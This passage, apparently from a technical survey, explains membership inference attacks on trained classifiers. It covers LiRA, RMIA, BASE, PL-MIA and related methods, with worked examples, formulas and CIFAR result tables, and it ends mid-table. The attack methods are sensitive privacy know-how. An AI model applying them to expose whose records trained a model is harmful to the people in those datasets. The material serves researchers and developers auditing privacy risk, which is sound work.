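Calibration takes extra computation. Jebreel and colleagues classify an attack as computationally demanding if it requires two or more extra models, as Attacks S, R and D do but Attack P does not. OUT models can be reused for many target models trained in the same way, while Attack D needs a new set of models for each target. Later work looked for methods that need less computation, including quantile regression, which predicts an example's threshold directly. The table compares the methods described here with the original average-loss rule.

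| Method | Threshold on the loss | Data the attacker needs | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeom and colleagues | Average training loss | The published average | 0 |
| Jayaraman and colleagues | One, for a chosen FPR | Records from the population, for training and testing | 1 |
| Song and Mittal | One per class | The same, with enough records in each class | 1 |
| Watson and colleagues | Average OUT loss on the example, minus a constant | Records from the population, for training and for choosing the constant | 1 (10 in some tests) |
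| Attack S | One per class, for a chosen FPR | Records from the population, for training and testing | 29–999 |
| Attack P | One per target model | Fresh non-members, 400–1,000 per class | 0 |
| Attack R | One per example | Records from the population, without the example | 29–999 |
| Attack D | One per example and target model | The same, labelled by the target | 29–999 per target |

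## 2021 to 2022: testing the attack at low false-positive rates

Until 2021, researchers mostly judged membership attacks by balanced accuracy or AUC. In a paper that December, Carlini and colleagues argued that neither measure shows whether an attack can confidently identify any training-set member.

"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" compares two hypothetical attacks to show that balanced accuracy cannot distinguish a serious breach from a useless attack. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about each person. Both have an overall accuracy of 50.05%, since A's is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5. But among a million people, A determines with certainty whether 1,000 of them were in the training set, and the attacker knows which 1,000. B's answer about any one person is hardly better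 than a coin toss.

Balanced accuracy also counts both kinds of error equally, though false accusations are usually worse for an attacker than missed members. When members are rare, even a low false-positive rate (FPR) produces many false accusations relative to correct ones. If one person in 100 is a member, an attack that finds every member at an FPR of 1% still makes about one false accusation for each correct one. AUC has a similar weakness because it averages over all FPRs, including those above 50%, which no attacker would accept.

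This is why Carlini and colleagues recommend the true-positive rate (TPR) at a very low FPR as the main measure. They plot the ROC curve on logarithmic scales to make this region visible. They avoid precision because it depends on the prior, which is often unknown.

### A detector of non-members

"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" tested the global loss threshold on a CIFAR-10 network with 92% test accuracy, using its 25,000 training images and 25,000 others. The balanced accuracy was about 60%, but of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack is most confident of membership, only 48% were members. Of the 1% with the highest loss, none were.

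With 500 pictures in each group, 48% is within sampling error of 50%, so the lowest losses, which belong to easy pictures, contained essentially no information about membership. A very high loss almost proves that a picture was not in the training set, because the network fits almost all of its training pictures. The loss threshold therefore detects non-members well, but an insurer would learn very little from finding out that someone was not in a clinic's HIV data.

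The attack did no better than guessing at any FPR below 20%. At an FPR of 0.1%, its TPR was 0.0%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. This shortfall probably comes from rounding. The TPR rose to 0.1% when Carlini and colleagues rescaled the losses without changing their order, which can change the TPR only if rounding had made different losses equal.

Watson and colleagues had noticed a related problem with accuracy. When they reduced the share of members among the test records, the loss attack's accuracy rose sharply, because the most accurate threshold labelled nearly every record a non-member.

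### The best test at a fixed false-positive rate

The attack that Carlini and colleagues designed for low FPRs is the Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA. It treats membership as a choice between two hypotheses about where the target model's parameters θ came from: the distribution of models trained with the example (IN) or without it (OUT). The likelihood ratio is

Λ = p(θ | IN) / p(θ | OUT)

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, from 1933, states that no test with the same FPR has a higher TPR than one that answers "member" whenever Λ exceeds a cut-off c. The proof compares this ratio test with any other test whose FPR is no higher, leaving aside the models for which both answer "member". Among the models that only the ratio test flags, the total IN probability is at least c times the total OUT probability. Among those that only the other test flags, it is at most c times. Because the other test's FPR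 is no higher, the models that only it flags have no more total OUT probability than those that only the ratio test flags, and therefore no more total IN probability. A test's TPR is the total IN probability of the models it flags, so the other test's TPR is no higher.

Nobody can compute these densities for a network with millions of parameters, so LiRA replaces θ with a single number, the target's loss on the example. This discards no information about the example's membership if θ follows the exponential distribution that Sablayrolles and colleagues assumed and the other members are fixed. Without that assumption, the new test is still, by the lemma, the best of those that use only this number, provided the attacker knows its IN and OUT distributions.

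The attacker estimates the distributions from shadow models. Simply counting how often OUT models have a loss as low as the target's would take at least 1,000 of them per example to reach an FPR of 0.1%. Fitting a normal distribution takes far fewer, because it needs only an average and a variance. Cross-entropy losses are a bad fit, since they crowd together near zero and have a long tail. Carlini and colleagues instead use the log-odds of the correct label, a step known as logit scaling:

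s = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.99 and 0.9999 have losses of 0.69, 0.01 and 0.0001, but log-odds of 0, 4.6 and 9.2. The log-odds always rise when the loss falls, so they contain the same information, and the exact likelihood ratio for an example would be the same on either scale. Only the normal approximation improves.

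When p is very close to one, a computer may round 1 − p to zero. Computing 1 − p by adding up the probabilities of the wrong classes is more accurate, but it requires the target's full output rather than just its loss.

The complete attack works as follows.

1. The attacker trains N shadow models on random subsets of the available data, chosen so that each example is in half of them.
2. For each example, the attacker computes s on every shadow model and finds the average and standard deviation separately for the IN models (μ_in, σ_in) and the OUT models (μ_out, σ_out).
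3. The attacker queries the target, computes its s, and compares the heights of the two normal curves at that point:

ln Λ = ln(σ_out / σ_in) + (s − μ_out)² / (2σ_out²) − (s − μ_in)² / (2σ_in²)

4. The attacker answers "member" if Λ exceeds the cut-off.

The attack uses the same shadow models for every example. Training one CIFAR-10 network took six minutes, so training 256 takes about 26 hours of computing time.

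### The truck and the cat again

In the earlier example, the target had a loss of 0.02 on a truck it had not trained on and 0.60 on a half-hidden cat it had trained on. The table adds invented averages and standard deviations for the shadow models.

| | Truck (non-member) | Cat (member) |
|---|---|---|
| Target's log-odds, s | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| OUT average | 3.5 | −2.0 |
| IN average | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Standard deviation, IN and OUT | 0.6 | 0.6 |
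| ln Λ | 0.21 | 6.67 |
| Likelihood ratio Λ | 1.2 | about 790 |

For the cat, the calculation is (2.2² − 0.2²) / (2 × 0.6²) = 6.67. The target's result is therefore about e^6.67 ≈ 790 times as probable if the cat was in the training set as if it was not, even though the target's loss on the cat is thirty times its loss on the truck.

When the two standard deviations are equal, the attack's power against an example depends only on the separation d = (μ_in − μ_out)/σ. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, give a formula that, for normal distributions, becomes

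TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + d)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At an FPR of 0.1%, Φ⁻¹ is −3.09. The cat has d = 4 and a TPR of 82%, while the truck has d = 0.5 and a TPR of 0.5%. In a simplified model of fine-tuning, Tobaben and colleagues also show that d shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples per class, so four times as many cats would halve it.

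When the IN and OUT standard deviations differ, high confidence in the correct label can count as evidence against membership. If the cat's IN standard deviation were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the wider OUT curve would be higher on both sides of the IN curve, and this would happen whenever the target gave the correct label a probability above about 0.95. The effect is a product of the normal approximation, and a sensible attacker would disregard it.

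### Without IN models

To train IN models, the attacker must know which examples they want to test. An offline version of LiRA avoids this by using only OUT models, which the attacker can train in advance. Its score is the probability that an OUT model would have log-odds no higher than the target's:

score = Φ((s − μ_out) / σ_out)

For an FPR of 0.1%, the attacker answers "member" if s is more than 3.09 standard deviations above the OUT average. The threshold is −0.15 for the cat and 5.35 for the truck. The target's log-odds are 0.2 and 3.9, so the attack correctly labels the cat a member and the truck a non-member. This is Attack R with a fitted curve in place of observed percentiles, which lets the attacker aim for an FPR lower than one divided by the number of OUT models. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* points out that using an OUT distribution for each example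 makes the method both strong and computationally demanding.

Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) show in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* that, for a single example, the offline test is as good as the full likelihood ratio if and only if the IN and OUT standard deviations are equal. The offline test also has the same FPR for every example if the OUT scores are normal. The full attack's FPR varies between examples. With a cut-off of Λ = 10, it is 0.5% for the cat and less than one in a million for the truck.

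This uneven treatment helps an attacker who wants to identify as many members as possible for a given number of false accusations, but it is a problem for a developer who wants to know the average person's risk at a fixed FPR. When Jälkö and colleagues pooled the likelihood ratios of many examples, as researchers usually do, the resulting TPR overstated that risk.

### The likelihood ratio and the Bayes posterior

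With the other members fixed, Theorem 1 of Sablayrolles and colleagues converts Λ and the prior λ into a membership probability. This probability increases with Λ, so if every example has the same prior, ranking examples by either quantity gives the same order. Answering "member" when Λ exceeds c is the same as answering "member" when the probability exceeds λc/(λc + 1 − λ). The cat's ratio of 790 gives a membership probability of 0.999 if λ is 0.5 and 0.89 if λ is 0.01.

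The 2019 rule calculates Λ from the OUT models and an assumed temperature. Because the loss cannot fall below zero, no target could give the cat a Λ above about 8 at T = 1. LiRA instead measures the effect of training on the cat by comparing IN and OUT models, so it needs no temperature and has no such ceiling. But its shadow models have randomly chosen training sets, so, like MAST, it does not use what the target's outputs on other records reveal about those records' membership.

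### The comparison

Carlini and colleagues ran LiRA and earlier attacks on the same well-generalizing networks, using 256 shadow models. They chose each attack's threshold in hindsight from its ROC curve.

| Attack | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-100 | Balanced accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Balanced accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global loss threshold (Yeom and colleagues) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% | 78.0% |
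| Shokri and colleagues | 0.3% | 1.6% | 59.6% | 74.5% |
| Song and Mittal | 0.1% | 1.4% | 59.5% | 77.3% |
| MAST (Sablayrolles and colleagues) | 1.7% | 7.4% | 56.3% | 69.1% |
| Watson and colleagues | 1.3% | 5.4% | 59.1% | 70.1% |
| Long and colleagues | 2.2% | 4.7% | 53.5% | 54.5% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 63.8% | 82.6% |

On CIFAR-10, an FPR of 0.1% means wrongly labeling 25 of the 25,000 non-members as members. At that rate, LiRA finds about 2,100 of the 25,000 members, MAST finds 425, and the subtraction attack by Watson and colleagues finds 325. MAST and the attacks by Watson and colleagues and by Long and colleagues all calibrate to the individual example. These three have the lowest accuracy in the table, but at a low FPR they find far more members than the three attacks listed above them. The attack by Long and colleagues is the extreme case, with accuracy close to random guessing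 because it makes confident guesses only about unusual records.

Part of LiRA's lead comes from extra queries. It also queries the target with mirrored and shifted copies of each picture, as the developer did in training. Adding its components to the older attacks one at a time gives these TPRs on CIFAR-10:

| | Starting from Watson and colleagues (OUT models only) | Starting from MAST (IN and OUT models) |
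|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| With log-odds instead of loss | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| With normal distributions | 4.7% | 5.6% |
| With altered copies | 7.1% | 8.4% |

With one query each, LiRA finds about three times as many members as MAST. The effects of the components also depend on each other. On CIFAR-100, only switching MAST to log-odds cut its TPR from 7.4% to 2.8%, but adding the normal distributions as well raised it to 24.1%.

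The attacker does not need to know exactly how the target was trained. In a test on a larger image dataset, the attack worked just as well when the shadow models' data had no overlap with the target's training set, but less well when the images came from a different source. When the attacker guessed the wrong architecture for one off-the-shelf network, the TPR fell from about 5% to 4%. With fewer than 64 shadow models, the attack works better with one IN and one OUT standard deviation shared across all examples, because per-example estimates are too noisy.

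The absolute figures are probably too high. Jälkö and colleagues point out that when all models train on random halves of one fixed pool, their training sets overlap and the models vary less than they would with fresh data. If the choice of data caused all the variation, the measured variance would be half its true value and d would be about 1.4 times too large. A measured separation of 4, like the cat's, would then correspond to a true separation of 2.8, and the TPR would fall from 82% to 40%. The same bias affects every attack in the comparison, so their ranking is more reliable than the figures themselves. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, LiRA was also much weaker against models trained to avoid overconfidence.

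### Less accurate, but more revealing

MAST's balanced accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 3 percentage points lower than the global threshold's, but MAST identified hundreds of members while the global threshold identified almost none. A made-up population with three kinds of picture shows how this can happen. The score is MAST's threshold, midway between the average IN and OUT losses, minus the target's loss.

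| Kind of picture | Share | Loss if member | Loss if non-member | MAST threshold | Score if member | Score if non-member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Fairly hard | 10% | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Erratic | 10% | 0.1 | 0.6 or 3.4, equally often | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.45 or −2.35 |

A global loss threshold of 0.5 flags all the members and the 80% of non-members that are easy, for a balanced accuracy of 60%. It beats chance only because it rules out the hard non-members. A lower threshold cannot find members reliably, because the pictures with the lowest losses are the easy ones, which are equally likely to be members or non-members.

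MAST's best balanced accuracy is only 57.5%. Half of the erratic non-members score 0.45, above the fairly hard members at 0.25, so no cut-off separates the two groups. But a cut-off of 0.9 flags all the erratic members, a tenth of all members, with no false positives. Calibration has moved the hard members from the middle of the ranking to the top, where an attacker can identify them with confidence, but it has also introduced some mistakes lower down.

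Those mistakes occur because MAST, which uses only averages, treats a score of 0.45 as stronger evidence than a score of 0.25. On both kinds of hard picture, only members have a loss of 0.1, so a likelihood ratio that used the full distributions would find 20% of members with no false positives. Its balanced accuracy would be 60%, the same as the global threshold's.

In this population, the share of members that the ideal attack exposes equals the share of non-members that the global threshold rules out. Both groups consist of the hard pictures. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (Dodd, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) found a similar relation in real image classifiers. The members most exposed to LiRA had a low loss on the target model but a high loss on models trained without them (OUT models), so training had moved them out of the high-loss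 tail.

Dodd and colleagues set the global threshold so that it missed only 0.1% of members, and measured the share of non-members it correctly ruled out. Across 10 architectures and four datasets, LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was roughly proportional to this share. Predictions based on the share had a typical error of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 8.6 points for predictions based on the gap between training and test accuracy. For datasets left out when fitting the relation, the error of the share-based predictions rose from 3.6 to 6.4 points. A developer can use the target's losses on its training and test data to estimate how many members LiRA would expose, without training any shadow models.

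## 2023 to 2026: cheaper approximations of the optimal rule

LiRA finds far more members at low false-positive rates than a global loss threshold does, but the attacker must first train many shadow models. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* still used 256 for each dataset, with 128 IN models and 128 OUT models for every example. For a large model, even one extra training run may be impractical. From 2023 on, researchers therefore looked for per-example thresholds that need few or no shadow models.

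### Other examples instead of other models

An attacker uses OUT models to estimate the loss an example would have if the target had not trained on it. The attacker can also estimate this loss using only queries, from the target's outputs on similar examples outside its training set.

Bertran and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression*, train one small model to predict the threshold from an example's features. To aim for an FPR of 1%, the attacker queries the target with many known non-members and records the log-odds s of the correct label for each. The small model then learns to predict the value t that only 1% of similar non-members exceed. The standard way to train such a model is to minimize this penalty:

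penalty = 0.99 × (s − t) if s is above t, and 0.01 × (t − s) if s is below t

Raising t by a small amount adds 0.01 times that amount to the penalty for each non-member below t and subtracts 0.99 times that amount for each non-member above t. These effects balance when 99% of non-members are below t. The attacker then calls z a member if its log-odds exceed the t predicted for z.

Like Attack P, the method tests fresh non-members on the target itself, but its threshold varies with the features. Its weakness is that examples with similar features can differ in difficulty. The half-hidden cat had log-odds of 0.2 on the target, while its OUT models averaged −2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.6. A threshold at their 99th percentile, −0.6, correctly identifies the cat as a member. If the log-odds of similar non-member pictures also average −2.0 but have a standard deviation of 1.5, the predicted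 threshold is 1.5 and the attack misses the cat. According to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, Bertran and colleagues nevertheless reported results competitive with LiRA's at low false-positive rates.

*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* proposes the neighbour attack, which requires no training. The attacker runs the offline LiRA test, but replaces the OUT models' log-odds on z with the target's log-odds on pictures that resemble z. These neighbours must be similar enough to z to be about as hard to classify, but not near-copies. A target that trained on z will also be unusually confident about a near-copy, so z's log-odds will not stand out.

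For neighbours, the attacker can pick the most similar pictures of the same class from the test set, or produce variations of z with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. A developer checking their own model can also measure the neighbours' log-odds on an early snapshot of the target, saved before it had memorized individual pictures.

For each setting, the researchers trained 64 image-classification networks and tested 500 images, each in the training set of half the networks. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% for generated neighbours measured on early snapshots. RelaxLoss is a defence that keeps the training loss from falling too low, and DP-SGD adds noise during training to provide differential privacy.

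| Dataset and training | Global loss threshold | Neighbours | Offline LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 23.4% | 85.0% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-100, no defence | 99.3% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10, RelaxLoss | 1.1% | 21.5% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10, DP-SGD | 0.7% | 2.5% | 12.2% |

These rates are far higher than in other tests because the researchers gave all 500 pictures wrong labels. A network rarely labels a picture of a dog "ship" with confidence unless it has trained on that picture with that label. On CIFAR-100 this made the test so easy that even the global threshold found nearly every member. The neighbour figures are also optimistic because the researchers reported the best of several generator settings and chose the snapshot that exposed the most members. An outsider without snapshots would do worse. With test-set neighbours on CIFAR-100, the attack found 74.9% of members without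 a snapshot and 99.0% with one.

### RMIA: comparing an example with random ones

Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2024), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, kept the shadow models but reduced what the attacker must estimate from them. LiRA compares models trained with z to models trained without it. Their attack, RMIA, compares models trained with z to models trained with some other example x in its place, and repeats this for many x drawn from the population. Its score is

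score(z) = share of population examples x for which p(θ | z) / p(θ | x) ≥ γ

where p(θ | z) is the probability density of the target's parameters if z was in the training set, and γ is a constant that the attacker chooses. The attacker answers "member" if the score exceeds a cut-off β.

Nobody can compute p(θ | z) directly, but Bayes' rule rewrites it as p(z | θ) × p(θ) / p(z), and p(θ) cancels from the ratio. For a classifier, p(z | θ) is the target's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the correct label. The attacker estimates p(z) by the average confidence of the shadow models. Define

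r(z) = target's confidence on z / shadow models' average confidence on z

and the score becomes

score(z) = share of population examples x for which r(z) / r(x) ≥ γ

With OUT models only, the truck has a ratio of about 1.01 and the cat a ratio of about 4.5. Suppose five population pictures have ratios of 0.6, 0.9, 0.98, 1.02 and 1.3. With γ = 1, the cat scores 1 because its ratio is higher than all five, and the truck scores 0.6 because its ratio is higher than three of them. With γ = 2, the cat still scores 1, but the truck scores 0. The attacker needs only an average confidence for each example, which a few shadow models can estimate fairly well.

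### BASE: an approximation of the Bayes rule

RMIA's designers derived it as a hypothesis test. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* reaches almost the same attack from the 2019 theorem with T = 1. There the threshold τ(z) depends on R, the other records and their memberships, so the membership probability is an average over R. BASE, the attack in the paper, replaces the models that training would produce for each particular R with one distribution of models trained on random subsets of the pool. Then τ(z) no longer depends on R, and there is nothing left to average over. The attacker estimates τ(z) from K shadow models with losses ℓ_1 to ℓ_K on z:

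τ(z) ≈ −ln( (1/K) × Σ exp(−ℓ_k) )

Since exp(−ℓ) is a model's confidence in the correct label, the score simplifies to

τ(z) − ℓ(θ, z) ≈ ln( target's confidence / shadow models' average confidence ) = ln r(z)

This is nearly the formula that Sablayrolles and colleagues derived for MAST but replaced with a fitted midpoint in their experiments.

BASE is equivalent to RMIA with γ = 1 because both scores increase with r(z). BASE's score is the membership probability σ(ln r(z) + ln(λ/(1 − λ))). RMIA's score is the share of population examples whose ratio is at most r(z). This share increases strictly with r(z) if the tested examples belong to the population. Both attacks therefore rank all examples in the same order and have the same ROC curve.

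The argument nearly extends to other values of γ. RMIA's score is then the share of population examples with a ratio of at most r(z)/γ. This share never falls as r(z) rises, so RMIA can give the same score to two examples that BASE separates, but it can't reverse their order. Ties matter most when the attacker compares each example with only a few others. With 25 population examples, the score can take only 26 values, too few to single out the most exposed members.

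BASE needs fewer queries than RMIA because the attacker doesn't need the models' outputs on the population examples. With 32 shadow models and 2,500 population examples, testing one example takes 33 queries with BASE and over 82,000 with RMIA. A developer who tests every example in the pool saves no queries, because they must query the models on all of them anyway. BASE also doesn't reduce the number of shadow models, and training them usually takes more compute than the queries.

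### What "Bayes-optimal" leaves out

BASE approximates the optimal rule in several ways:

- It assumes the exponential distribution of parameters and sets the temperature to 1.
- It ignores what the target's outputs on other examples reveal about their membership. For the two photographs of a rare bird, it would make the same mistake as MAST.
- It estimates an average over all possible models from a handful.
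- It averages over IN and OUT models together, while the 2019 theorem defines τ with OUT models alone.

Mixing IN and OUT models can badly distort the membership probability. Suppose every IN model gives an example's correct label a probability of 1 and every OUT model gives it almost 0. A target model with a confidence of 1 has almost certainly trained on the example. But the shadow models' average confidence is 0.5, so r(z) is 2, and with λ = 0.5 BASE gives a membership probability of only two thirds. The score can still rank examples well.

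An attacker with only OUT models multiplies the logarithm of their average confidence by a constant α between 0 and 1:

offline score = −ℓ(θ, z) − α × ln(average OUT confidence)

The paper introduces α to compensate for the missing IN models, whose confidence would have raised the average. Setting α = 1 gives the theorem's formula at T = 1, and setting α = 0 gives the plain loss-threshold attack. The offline version is therefore a compromise between a global and a per-example threshold, and the attacker tunes α by attacking one of their own shadow models.

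RMIA's designers argued that with γ = 1, a cut-off of β = 0.99 gives an FPR of 1%. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 32 shadow models, *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* found an FPR of 0.11% and a TPR of 1.9% at this cut-off. The FPR was below 1% because half of the pool were members. The cut-off flags the top 1% of the whole pool, and nearly all of those were members. At a true FPR of 1%, the attack would have found 5.9% of members.

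### Results with up to 32 shadow models

The paper's image experiments used ten target networks for CIFAR-10 and ten for CIFAR-100, all trained with augmentation and early stopping. The CIFAR-10 networks averaged 94% accuracy on training images and 80% on test images, and the CIFAR-100 networks averaged 76% and 50%. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Shadow models used per picture | CIFAR-10: BASE | RMIA | LiRA | CIFAR-100: BASE | RMIA | LiRA |
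|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32, IN and OUT | 1.66% | 1.66% | 1.32% | 4.11% | 4.11% | 2.47% |
| 16, OUT only | 1.64% | 1.57% | 0.94% | 3.07% | 2.07% | 1.60% |
| 8, IN and OUT | 1.19% | 1.19% | 0.85% | 2.81% | 2.81% | 1.60% |
| 4, OUT only | 1.23% | 1.19% | 0.78% | 2.45% | 1.45% | 1.26% |

BASE and RMIA give identical results with IN and OUT models, as the theorem implies, and both find more members than LiRA. Their lead on CIFAR-10 is small compared with the variation between target models, which was about 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of TPR for each attack. With only OUT models, BASE does best at this FPR, but on CIFAR-100 with 16 models its AUC is 0.714, below LiRA's 0.723. Using only OUT models saved no compute in this experiment, because the researchers trained 32 or 8 models and ignored the IN half for each picture.

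BASE and RMIA also degraded less than LiRA when the attacker guessed the training procedure wrong. In a test on graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network such as linked scientific papers, the shadow models had a different architecture and optimizer from the target. LiRA's AUC fell by about 20 percentage points, roughly twice as much as BASE's or RMIA's.

### PL-MIA: pairwise comparison with LiRA's ratio

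Outputs often vary less from model to model among IN models than among OUT models. LiRA uses this difference, but RMIA does not. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (Niu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) combines LiRA's ratio with RMIA's comparisons in an attack called PL-MIA, which has four steps.

1. The attacker computes g, the logarithm of LiRA's likelihood ratio, for the tested example z and for a set of population examples that they treat as non-members.
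2. For each population example x, they take the difference g(z) − g(x).
3. They convert each difference into a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if z were also a non-member: p = Φ(−(g(z) − g(x)) / σ_Δ). Here σ_Δ is the standard deviation of such differences between non-members.
4. They average tan(π × (0.5 − p)) over all the population examples.

RMIA gives a small difference and a very large one the same weight. The tangent instead maps a p-value of 0.5 to 0, 0.01 to about 32 and 0.0001 to about 3,183, so a few very strong comparisons can decide the outcome.

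Niu and colleagues used 254 shadow models and measured the TPR at an FPR of 0.01%, which allows only two or three false positives on CIFAR. On CIFAR-10, PL-MIA identified 4.5% of members, RMIA 4.4% and LiRA 3.3%. On CIFAR-100, PL-MIA identified 16.8%, RMIA 12.7% and LiRA 11.6%.

It is unclear how much of this lead over LiRA comes from the pairwise comparisons. If the attacker compares every tested example with the same population examples, each p-value falls as g(z) rises, so PL-MIA ranks examples in the same order as LiRA. The comparisons can then help the attacker choose a threshold for each target, but they can't improve the target's ROC curve. Niu and colleagues prove that a version with votes has the same power as LiRA when the IN and OUT standard deviations are equal. Yet in their experiments, adding votes to LiRA's ratio raised the TPR at zero false positives on CIFAR-10 from 2.0%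 to 3.3%. Against boosted decision trees trained on shopping data, PL-MIA found 21.9% of members at zero false positives and LiRA found 0.8%. Differences this large probably have another source, such as population examples that vary from test to test or the way the researchers implemented the two attacks.

The benefit for setting thresholds is easier to show. If the p-values were ideal, a threshold of tan(π × (0.5 − FPR)) would give the desired FPR without extra data. On all three image datasets, the actual FPR stayed below the desired one.

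PL-MIA is not a cheap attack, as its TPR on CIFAR-100 at an FPR of 0.01% shows.

| Shadow models | LiRA | RMIA | PL-MIA | PL-MIA, pooled variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7% | 3.8% | 0.01% | 0.7% |
| 16 | 7.4% | 10.8% | 4.3% | 6.0% |
| 32 | 9.9% | 11.5% | 10.3% | 11.1% |
| 64 | 10.7% | 11.8% | 13.2% | 13.4% |

The method in the last column uses altered copies of each picture to get more data for estimating the variance. This helps when there are few models, but RMIA still does better with up to 32 models.

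### Estimating the variance from a few models

With eight shadow models, an example has only four IN and four OUT models. Four values can give a rough average, but their variance is often far from the true variance. The OUT models' log-odds on the truck, a non-member, average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the target's 3.9 is unremarkable. If the log-odds from four OUT models happen to have a standard deviation of only 0.1, then 3.9 is four standard deviations above the average, and offline LiRA wrongly classifies the truck as a member even at an intended FPR of 0.1%.

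Brännvall (2026), in *Exponential-Family Membership Inference*, shows that BASE, RMIA and LiRA are versions of the same likelihood-ratio test with different numbers of parameters. For each example, BASE estimates one parameter, the typical confidence, while LiRA estimates four, a mean and a variance for IN models and another pair for OUT models. Tests with more parameters can capture more of the evidence but need more data. Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, covering image and tabular data, the attacks with fewer parameters generally found more members at low false-positive rates with 8 shadow models, and those with more parameters found more with 254. The order reversed at around 32 to 64 models, much as in the tests of PL-MIA.

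LiRA's usual remedy is to share one variance across all examples below 64 shadow models. Brännvall replaces this abrupt switch with a Bayesian estimate, in an attack called BaVarIA. The attacker starts from the typical variance across all examples and treats it as a small number of extra observations. Leaving aside a term that corrects for unusual averages, the estimate is

variance = (w × typical variance + n × example's own variance) / (w + n)

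where n is the number of shadow models in the group and w is the weight of the typical variance. Take the truck with n = 4 and w = 2, a typical variance of 0.36 (0.6²) and a measured variance of 0.01 (0.1²). The estimate is 0.127, a standard deviation of 0.36. The target's log-odds are then only 1.1 standard deviations above the average, and the false accusation disappears. With 128 models in each group, the typical variance would have a weight of under 2%.

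With 64 shadow models and an FPR of 1%, BaVarIA had a higher TPR than LiRA in all 12 tests, averaging 27.2% against LiRA's 26.6%. With only OUT models the gap was larger, 24.6% against 21.6%, because the typical values also provide a rough estimate of the missing IN distribution. With both IN and OUT models, the gain is largest at intermediate numbers of shadow models, such as 1.8 percentage points with 32, and vanishes as the number grows. With four it was 0.3 points, and Brännvall recommends BASE or RMIA for such small numbers.

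Another Bayesian approach samples additional models instead of training them. In *How does Bayesian Sampling help Membership Inference Attacks?* (2025), the attacker trains one reference model and fits a normal distribution around its parameters (the Laplace approximation). Models sampled from this distribution provide the OUT scores for each example. Nguyen, Cinà and Barsky (2026), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference*, apply a similar idea to large models that answer questions about images. They report that their method needs only a single fine-tuning run and gets better results than standard reference-model attacks. However, models sampled around one trained model can vary less than separately trained models do.

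## 2024 to 2026: whether access to the parameters beats the loss

Nearly all the calibrated attacks since 2019 have used only the target model's outputs. Sablayrolles and colleagues had given a theoretical reason for this, arguing that for any fixed set of other members, the optimal rule uses the parameters only to compute the loss on the tested record. In 2024, Suri and colleagues argued that this is wrong for models trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. They derived a score that depends on the parameters directly, and it beat the best loss-based attack in some of their tests.

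### Where the exponential distribution fails

In the exponential distribution behind the 2019 result, the probability of particular parameters depends only on their total training loss. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics samples from this distribution if the step size shrinks towards zero. In ordinary training, the steps stay finite and are often large, and the noise comes from the choice of batches, so it depends on the data and the current parameters.

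The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those slopes change as the parameters change. Multiplying a gradient by the inverse of the Hessian gives an inverse-Hessian product, which estimates how far away the minimum is. For a single parameter with a slope of 6 and a second derivative of 3, the estimate is 6/3 = 2 units.

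Suri and colleagues describe the end of training in three steps, using results from 2021 on the noise in stochastic gradient descent.

1. Near a minimum θ*, the average training loss is approximately quadratic: L(θ) = L* + ½(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*), where L* is the loss at the minimum and H is the Hessian.
2. Training reaches a stationary state. The parameters keep moving around the minimum, but their distribution, which is roughly normal, no longer changes.
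3. The batch noise is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most. Its covariance is about 2L*H/b, where b is the batch size.

Let η be the step size, and leave out momentum and any penalty on large parameters. In a direction with curvature h, the two models of training then give the parameters different variances:

exponential distribution: T / (nh)

stochastic gradient descent: 2ηL* / (b(2 − ηh))

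Under the exponential distribution, a direction with ten times the curvature has a tenth of the variance. In stochastic gradient descent, higher curvature pulls the parameters back toward the minimum more strongly but also increases the batch noise, and the two effects nearly cancel. With η = 0.01, the variances for curvatures of 1 and 10 differ by only 5%. The probability of a set of parameters therefore depends mostly on its distance from the minimum, not on its training loss.

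### Two models with the same loss

A made-up model with two parameters shows how the parameters can then reveal more than the loss. The curvature is 10 for the first parameter and 1 for the second. Training without record z puts the minimum at (0, 0), and adding z moves it to (1, 1). For z to have this effect, its loss must fall ten times as fast along the first parameter as along the second. Two target models, at (0.55, 0) and (0.45, 1), have the same loss on z because 10 × 0.55 = 10 × 0.45 + 1.

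| Target | Squared distance from the minimum without z | Squared distance from the minimum with z | Same, weighted by curvature, without z | Same, weighted by curvature, with z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
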